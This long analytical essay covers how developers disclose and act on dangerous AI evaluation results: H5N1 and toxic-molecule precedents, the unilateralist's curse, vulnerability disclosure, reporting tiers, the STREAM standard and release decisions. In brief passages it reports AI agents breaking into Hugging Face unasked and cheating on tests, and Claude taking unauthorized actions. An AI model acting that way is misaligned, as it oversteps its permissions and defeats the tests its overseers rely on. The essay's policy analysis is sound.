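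The board had a reasonable case in December for cutting the details from these papers. Someone with a good laboratory and bad intentions would have been able to use them but unlikely to work them out alone. But cutting the details would also have kept them from people who could use them for defence. Those people worked in many countries, often far from the groups that made the discovery, and nobody had arranged to reach them privately.

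The board also became involved late. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, so anyone interested already knew that such a virus was possible. Months of public argument then made the experiments famous. By then the board could only limit the spread of the data. No known attack has been based on the papers, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that publishing was safe.

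### The toxic-molecule study

A case from drug research is closer to AI evaluation. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, used AI to look for new medicines. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company in 2020 to speak about how such software could be misused. Two of the company's scientists, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina, used the software to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

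The results made both men uncomfortable. They decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances, and with two colleagues they published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld details of the method from readers but let the reviewers see them. In a later presentation, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins adds that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute behind the conference, approved the paper before submission. He says the editor and reviewers then cut more than the authors had.

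Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the authors were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible. Others doubted that they had shown much of a threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, noted that past weapons programmes had often failed to make theoretical possibilities work in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022) replied in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review article, notes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested them.

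Withholding the method probably gave limited protection. The authors withheld the data but published the idea, and their software resembled programs that anyone could download. A skilled chemist who had read the paper might have managed without the missing details, though a less skilled one might not have.

The warning seems to have been worth more. Ekins and his co-authors had spent decades in the field and said the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them, so it was probably new to many others in the field. Ekins was soon invited to speak to chemical-weapons experts in The Hague and heard from the FBI. He also lists coverage by the BBC, *The Economist* and the *Washington Post*, among others. This publicity alerted defenders and may have alerted a few attackers. He still asks whether the paper should have been published, and recommends weighing the benefits and risks of such work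 before starting it.

### When several evaluators hold the same finding

Only one company had the list of toxic molecules, so its decision to withhold the list could work. When many people hold the same dangerous finding, any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten evaluators have a finding that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With *N* evaluators who each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

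None of the ten needs to be selfish or reckless. Each has a 90% chance of deciding correctly, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to an auction where the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The 65% figure depends on the evaluators making their mistakes independently. If all ten follow the advice of the same biosecurity expert, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful publication stays at 10%. Real evaluators read one another's work and often know one another, so the true figure is probably between the two.

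Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The evaluators could share their evidence and reasoning, which might settle the disagreement. This is difficult if they don't know who else has the finding, since they may be trying to avoid telling other people about it. An evaluator who can't consult the others can still consider what it would mean if she alone favoured publishing. Most likely, she would have overestimated the benefits, so she should publish only if the case for it looks much stronger than she would otherwise require.

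Evaluators could also hold a vote or let someone else decide, such as a regulator or a journal's security reviewers. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that an evaluator can go on believing the others are wrong as long as she doesn't act on it. Voting would work very well in the example, because a majority would favour publishing only if at least six of the ten made the same mistake. The chance of that is about 1 in 7,000 if their errors are independent. If a vote is impractical, each evaluator can try to predict how it would go.

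Too many vetoes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a useful warning needs approval from ten people, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. At least one of them will block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse. An evaluation report that needs approval from the developer's lawyers, its security team and several government agencies may be more likely to be wrongly blocked than rashly published.

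Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

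Unlike in many of the historical cases, an evaluator can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one, which favours caution. This is a good reason to wait while someone checks a dangerous detail, but a poor reason to delay a warning to people who could be protecting themselves in the meantime.

### Whether sharing capability information lowers risk

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that evaluators should share much more than they did. The centre's evaluations team, which later became METR, had run the TaskRabbit test and had just published some results on GPT-4 and Claude, but without transcripts or details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought the team should eventually publish its tasks, its results and detailed accounts of what models do well and badly. He thought it should even publish small improvements in agent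 design if it couldn't separate them from the results.

His main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A developer that doesn't realise what its model can do may not protect it well enough from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

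The main downside he considered was that impressive results might attract investment and speed up AI development, leaving less time to make it safe. He thought this risk was smaller than it looked. Developers already know roughly what their models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Many developers were also already moving about as fast as they could.

Christiano also argued that faster progress now would use up some of the easy improvements and so slow progress later. For improvements to agents, he guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow it by half a day later, when models were more powerful and a day of safety work was worth perhaps twice as much. The half day gained would then be worth about as much as the day lost. He thought the later slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 0 days, which would offset none of the loss, to 0.9 days. Overall, he estimated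 that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster development, but called this a wild guess.

Christiano accepted that a small group shouldn't take risks that most informed people oppose. He believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority of some relevant community opposed it. This reasoning is close to the imagined vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

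One person who replied to Christiano online agreed that sharing capability information was good overall, but rejected his further claim that better language-model agents would make AI safer. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could follow, while the critic expected developers to train them directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make them much harder to check. Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their own tests. That looks optimistic after the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents involved had cheated. Another person pointed out that the case for sharing doesn't depend on better agents making AI safer, because a better understanding of AI's capabilities is valuable even if better agents are dangerous.

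Christiano's estimates are less helpful on misuse, because he was mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control. The risk he weighed was faster development, not a terrorist learning how to get better answers from a model. His argument supports publishing a high score on a biology test, since officials and the public need to know about it, but it gives much less support to publishing the prompts that produced the score. Those prompts could help an attacker directly, and most officials would have no use for them.

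Another reply raised the worry that companies would compete for the highest score on a dangerous-capability test to show that they had the best model. It suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluations team had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Withholding the names would give companies less to boast about, but a hospital or a regulator would not know which model to worry about.

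## What to disclose, to whom and when

A developer that holds back part of a dangerous result can still tell some people about it. It can warn hospitals without giving them the prompts, or give a government institute the full result and the public a summary. How much each group should get depends on why it needs the information.

### The case for disclosure

People exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it. A company that stores explosives next to a row of houses, however carefully, should tell the residents, because they may want to move, buy insurance or object. A developer whose model can break into hospital networks also exposes hospitals to a risk they did not choose.

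People who could be harmed have a claim to a warning, which can be short. Residents near a warehouse need to know what is in it and what to do if it catches fire, but they don't need the code for the lock. Similarly, a hospital needs to know what kind of attack to expect and roughly how soon.

Outsiders also need evidence to check a developer's claim that its model is safe. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They add that good evidence helps prevent both too little caution and too much.

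Checking a result takes far more detail than warning people about it, and developers and other evaluators often leave that detail out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

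The details needed to check an evaluation result are often the ones most useful to an attacker. A warning has to reach everyone at risk, but a few qualified people can check the result on everyone's behalf. This is a reason to publicize the warning widely and limit who sees the details. The public then has to trust the checkers, so it should at least know who they are and what they saw.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

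Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a well-established compromise in software security between silence and full publication. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies this practice to flaws that its models find in other people's software.

1. A model finds a possible flaw, and a human security researcher confirms it.
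2. Anthropic tells the people who maintain the software, suggesting a fix if it can. They have 90 days before Anthropic aims to publish.
3. If they don't reply within 30 days, Anthropic takes the matter to an outside coordinator. If they are making progress as the deadline approaches, they can ask for 14 more days.
4. Once a fix is available, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

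If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a fix within 7 days and may allow another 7.

A disclosure deadline stops a slow company from leaving its customers exposed indefinitely, but it can expose them before a fix is ready. The usual period is 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, which describes how Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 when Google enforced it rigidly.

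AI is straining this system. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, about 12%. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without Anthropic noticing. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic says it tries to send reports no faster than they can handle them.

### Why capabilities are harder to disclose

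The same procedure works reasonably well for a way around one model's safeguards. A red-teamer can tell the developer, wait for it to improve its classifiers and then publish. The procedure works much less well for the dangerous capability itself, because there may be nothing to patch. If a model can help someone make a virus, the remedy may be a vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, and neither is likely to be ready in 90 days.

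There may also be no single party to notify. A web browser's maker is responsible for fixing its flaws, but a model's ability to attack networks concerns every organisation that has a network. A developer can't tell all of them and expect the news to stay private.

The deadline also differs from the one in software disclosure, where whoever finds a flaw sets a deadline to put pressure on the software's maker. Defenders against a dangerous AI capability have until another developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, and nobody can extend that time.

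A 2024 proposal for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities" tried to adapt the software model to these conditions. It was written for the United States and defines three roles. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders. These are mainly government agencies grouped by type of risk, but also include AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. The defenders then get as much time as possible to respond before the public hears about the capability.

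The proposal describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government uses the same ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves an open-source biological design tool so that it helps with designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, so the government tracks its progress and gradually develops countermeasures. Early notice still helps defenders in the second case, though much less than in the first.

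Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A developer worried about liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another might report nothing because it was unsure of its legal protection. The proposal also built on reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

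Without a public coordinator, the developer chooses whom to tell. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Brew, the partners had at first asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later loosened them so that important findings could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme excluded most of the bodies that supervise banks. A public coordinator might have included those bodies from the start, but it would also have had to keep thousands of unpatched flaws secret.

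### Reporting tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts what evaluators learn from biological tests into three tiers according to who should see it.

The first tier is public. It covers the research question, the general method, who took part, which models the evaluators tested, an example task, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators should report results on public benchmarks in full.

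The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It includes the full threat model (who might attack, with what and how), detailed methods and interpretation of the results, and the techniques used to raise the model's performance.

The third tier is private and covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. The developer may still share this information with people who need it for a decision, such as national security officials. Evaluators can share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

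The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish their techniques, but others feared this would help attackers. The forum's compromise is to publish general information, such as the hours spent and whether the model had tools, and restrict the rest.

The right tier depends on the result for the models tested, example tasks, analysis method, main findings, threat model, detailed interpretation, elicitation techniques and specific weaknesses. For example, if a test reveals an exploitable weakness, an evaluator may have to withhold the model's name. The research question, the participants' backgrounds and the study's limitations normally stay public whatever the result.

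Some experts told the forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need evidence to check such a claim, and describing a test that the model failed gives an attacker little help. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk.

This makes sense as protection against misuse, but it also means that readers can infer from a very thin report that the model is dangerous. And a developer that chooses the tier after seeing the result can call an embarrassing finding hazardous. This would be harder if the developer had written down in advance which results would lead it to withhold which details, and had given a copy to someone outside the company. The forum's members also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which the brief sometimes cites alongside the risk of misuse, as it does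 for training data.

### Sorting one report

The table shows how the tiers might apply to material from a trial like Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, in which biologists wrote protocols for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA.

| Material from the trial | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The question, the size of each group and the participants' training | Public | Readers need these to interpret the result, and they give an attacker almost nothing |
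| The model's name, the average number of critical failures and Anthropic's mark of 1.8 | Public, unless they reveal a weakness people could exploit | They tell defenders how close the model is to a dangerous level |
| A sample task with the virus removed | Public | It shows how hard the work was |
| The small groups and unequal time limits | Public | They stop readers from trusting the averages too much |
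| The full threat model, including the virus and the hardest steps | Restricted | Other evaluators can check whether the task suits the threat, but an attacker could use it as a plan |
| The rubric's 18 critical failures | Restricted | They amount to a list of mistakes to avoid |
| The detailed prompts and tools | Restricted | Experts can judge the elicitation, but an attacker could copy it |
| The completed protocols | Undisclosed | The best ones may be close to working instructions |
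| Any method of getting the same help from the public version of a model | Undisclosed until fixed | Anyone with an account could use it |

"Undisclosed" in the table means that only the developer, the evaluators and officials with a specific need see the material.

If the best protocol had contained no critical failures, Anthropic should still have said publicly that a participant had produced a complete protocol, because governments and laboratories would have needed to prepare. But it might have withheld the analysis of which steps the model had helped with, instead of sharing it with a restricted group. A low average score would not make the rubric safe to publish, because an attacker could use it with a better model.

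### The STREAM standard

The forum's tiers set out who may see what. With advice from 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a standard for what a developer's report should contain. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and leaves uplift trials and red teaming for later.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **The threat:** what danger the test is about, which scores would count for or against the capability, and an example question.
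- **The test:** how many questions it has, and how the evaluators wrote and graded them.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they got it to do its best.
- **Performance:** the scores, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **The baseline:** how well people did, or another useful comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and who disagreed.

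A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure only how well the developer reported the test, so a report could get full marks for describing a very bad test, as long as it gave readers enough information to see that the test was bad.

Some criteria require details that may be dangerous to publish. A developer can black out the sensitive parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how difficult it is. It can also use third-party attestation, which means giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement about them in the report. Readers then know that someone competent has examined the elicitation, but not how to repeat it. The statement is only as reliable as the body that makes it, and readers cannot tell whether a vague statement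 hides doubts.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the STREAM standard to grade reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM was published. Reed and colleagues counted STREAM's 28 criteria as 23, because some are alternatives to each other. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23, at least one partly met another 8, and none met the remaining 7.

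Individual tests did worse than this. The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

Missing details could seriously mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report did say which version it had used, but not that this could hide the difference between the models. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report.)

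The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, though, the experts had taken a harder version.

All three graders had helped to write the standard, so they may have been inclined to think its criteria important. But they graded most tests independently before comparing notes, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The grades are also more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the reports of 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, for example, gave the thresholds it had set for two automated virology tasks, which is the kind of information the criteria on threats require.

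### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a helpful-only model, the protected version it plans to release, or both. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test both and report both results, because either result can mislead on its own.

They illustrate this with four models from 2024. They estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused, then counted how many of 39 openly dangerous questions each model answered. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o answered about half of the dangerous questions and o1 only 10–15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also answered 10–15% of the dangerous questions, but got only about 45% of the multiple-choice ones right.

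A report that gave only the knowledge scores would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, and one that gave only the refusals would make o1 and Gemini look equally risky. With both results, a regulator can see that GPT-4o needed better safeguards and that the priority for o1 was to stop anyone from stealing the model or removing its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues don't treat these numbers as a real safety assessment. They had no access to the models without safeguards, and 39 questions is a small sample.

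One objection is that a developer needs only one good reason to think its model is safe. If the helpful-only version can't help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether the released version refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will need working safeguards for its next model and can learn now whether they work. This is a good reason to run both tests, but a weaker reason to publish both results when the model is harmless.

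Testing only the helpful-only version of a model can also underestimate its capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the helpful-only version, perhaps because the training that removed the helpful-only version's refusals also made it less capable.

If developers publish both results, attackers can see how much they would gain by getting round the safeguards, and which models are very capable and rarely refuse. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least say publicly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and give the full results to a government institute when publishing them would be dangerous. The institute would then write a summary for the public.

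### Managed access in the Paraphrase Project

Researchers can also keep dangerous material out of a paper and let qualified people apply for it, as Microsoft's Paraphrase Project did in 2025. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. For the project, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and viral proteins so that their sequences looked different but their structures might still work, and found that the screening software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers, so it did not show how many of the redesigned proteins would function.

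Wittmann and colleagues told the people who could fix the problem before telling the public. The software's makers improved their programs, which then caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, controls access to the rest. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and experts review their requests. Approved applicants sign agreements on how they will use the material. The scheme also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for finding a new custodian if the nonprofit closes.

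Officials had looked for an arrangement like this during the dispute over the H5N1 papers but never found a workable one. The reviewers may still refuse a good researcher from an unfamiliar institution or approve someone who leaks the data. For AI evaluations, the arrangement would suit test questions and grading rubrics, which other evaluators need. It would be much less suitable for a method of getting round a public model's safeguards, because after a single leak anyone could use the method until the developer blocked it.

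### Cryptographic commitments

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that they could not describe the flaws that had not yet been fixed, which were over 99% of the total. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

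They therefore published cryptographic commitments to some of the flaws. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work out a detailed document from its string. Anthropic could publish the string in April and the document months later, and anyone could check that the two matched. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

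A commitment proves that Anthropic had a particular document by a particular date and has not changed it since, but not that the document describes a real flaw, because any text can be hashed. Readers can judge that only when Anthropic reveals the document, so the commitments are worth little if Anthropic misses its deadlines.

Soon after Anthropic launched a public ledger of its findings, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline. VulnCheck also said that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicts itself. In the policy, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever comes first, but also says it will generally wait 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

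By 2 November the ledger contained 7,349 hashes, and Anthropic had published details of many findings whose waiting period was over. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays in the ledger and is marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the withdrawals.

Before a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer could publish a hash of its pass mark and planned analysis. If it later gave the plan to a regulator, the regulator could check that the developer had not changed the pass mark after seeing the score. A public list of all such hashes would make it harder for a developer to prepare several plans and reveal only the most flattering one.

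### What the law requires

As of December 2026, developers of the most capable models have some legal duties to report on them, but mostly in summary.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including its evaluations. They publish a summary only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

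California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they cut and why. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

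New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's requirement that developers explain their redactions is especially useful because it lets readers distinguish a test the developer withheld from one it never ran. But a summary of the results can still be very short, and a developer could probably comply with SB 53 without giving an example question or describing its elicitation in the detail STREAM recommends.

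### The confidential White House framework

The federal government's arrangement is much more secretive. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for testing the models by the beginning of August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Taking part is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say which companies took part.

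Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". CBS News noted that the public could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework.

The government has good reasons to keep some results secret, since officials may test for attacks on classified systems or for weapons that nobody should describe in public. It could also argue that a published standard would help developers train their models to pass. These are reasons to withhold the test questions and some of the findings, but not to hide which broad risks the government tests for, who took part or what happens when a model does badly. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being tested, thinks evaluators should normally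 publish the research question, the general method and the overall level of risk.

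## Deciding on release after a model tests as dangerous

After warning the right people and writing a careful report, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, add safeguards, limit access to some users or keep it inside the company. It can't ignore the test result, but it is less clear what the result obliges it to do.

### From knowledge to duty

The case for a duty to act on a dangerous result has three premises.

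1. The developer knows that releasing its model would put other people at serious risk.
2. It can reduce that risk at a bearable cost.
3. Anyone who knows they are about to put others at serious risk, and can reduce the risk at a bearable cost, must do so.
4. So the developer must reduce the risk.

The third premise is hard to deny. If a mechanic tells a taxi driver that her brakes are failing, she must stop carrying passengers until someone repairs them, even if she loses a day's fares. She has to bear more of the cost than a passer-by would because she is creating the danger. Similarly, a factory that can't afford to dispose of its toxic waste safely has to stop producing it. Lost revenue is therefore rarely a good enough reason for a developer to release a dangerous model. Losses to other people carry more weight, for example if withholding the model would slow the search for a new antibiotic.

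The word "knows" in the first premise is too strong. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies have not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. But the taxi driver would have to stop even if she only had good reason to think her brakes were failing. How good the reason must be depends on the stakes, as with the cut-offs worked out earlier.

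The conclusion is only that the developer must reduce the risk. Withholding the model is one way to do that, but the developer has to withhold it only if no option with smaller drawbacks would reduce the risk enough.

### Whether safeguards make release acceptable

Developers often say that their safeguards make a dangerous model safe enough to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Developers who make this argument accept that they have a duty to reduce the risk and claim to have fulfilled it.

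Whether a developer should release a model that tests as dangerous depends on the evidence that its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a good standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

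Testers should have enough time to search thoroughly for ways around a model's safeguards. If they had only a few days, their failure to find one is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also do little about a model that misbehaves without being asked. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused some of its training by the start of September because of unauthorised actions by Claude. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work.

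### Giving defenders access first

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who have to fix them. If its developer keeps it from everyone, defenders go without a tool that attackers may soon get from another company. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but a poor one for immediate general release, which would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

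The head start also has to be long enough for defenders to use. By November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only a small share of the flaws it had reported in open-source projects, and biological defences usually take longer.

Each new partner also adds some risk, because its staff could misuse the model or have their passwords stolen. A developer therefore has to include the people who need to prepare while keeping the group small enough to supervise.

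### The competitor who will release anyway

A developer may also argue that withholding its model is pointless because a competitor will soon release one just as dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the competitor is to do so and how much danger a second model would add.

Suppose one dangerous model on the market creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack over the next year, and two create a 1.2% chance. A developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a competitor is about to release such a model. If the developer withholds its own, the chance of an attack is 0.7 × 1%, or 0.7%. If it releases, the chance is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 1.2%, or 1.14%. Withholding still lowers the risk by 0.44 percentage points, compared with a full point if there were no competitor.

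The competitor may be reasoning in the same way, so both could release dangerous models that neither wanted on the market.

Anthropic has a better version of this argument, in which the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace if careful developers stop while others carry on, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). It thought a credible slowdown would need several leading companies, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Checking would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

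This is a reason for a careful company to stay near the front of the field, but it doesn't mean the company must release any particular model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which, according to The Next Web, topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI. Anthropic held back a model without losing its position, though this is only one case and the delay was short.

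The argument is also in tension with Anthropic's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this often works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, they might also copy a decision to hold back a dangerous model. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

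### Commitments made in advance

Deciding how to respond to a dangerous result is easier before anyone has seen it. A developer can promise to add certain safeguards or delay the release if a model reaches a certain level of capability. It makes this promise before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can later check whether the developer kept it. The promise also makes a decision depend on the test result, which might otherwise have no value.

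Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, around commitments of this kind, and says they worked in some ways. It developed better classifiers to meet its own standard for models that might help with biological and chemical weapons, and put that standard's safeguards, called ASL-3, into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

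Many of these policies commit companies to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards are not the only reason for the low scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The scores cover only written policies, and some companies may have been more careful in practice.

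A precise commitment is better, but the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has a much higher threshold. A model now reaches the threshold only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

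Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy did not require one, and version 3.0 of the policy treats sabotage as a separate risk. But an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic raised the threshold because the old one was badly designed or because a model was about to reach it.

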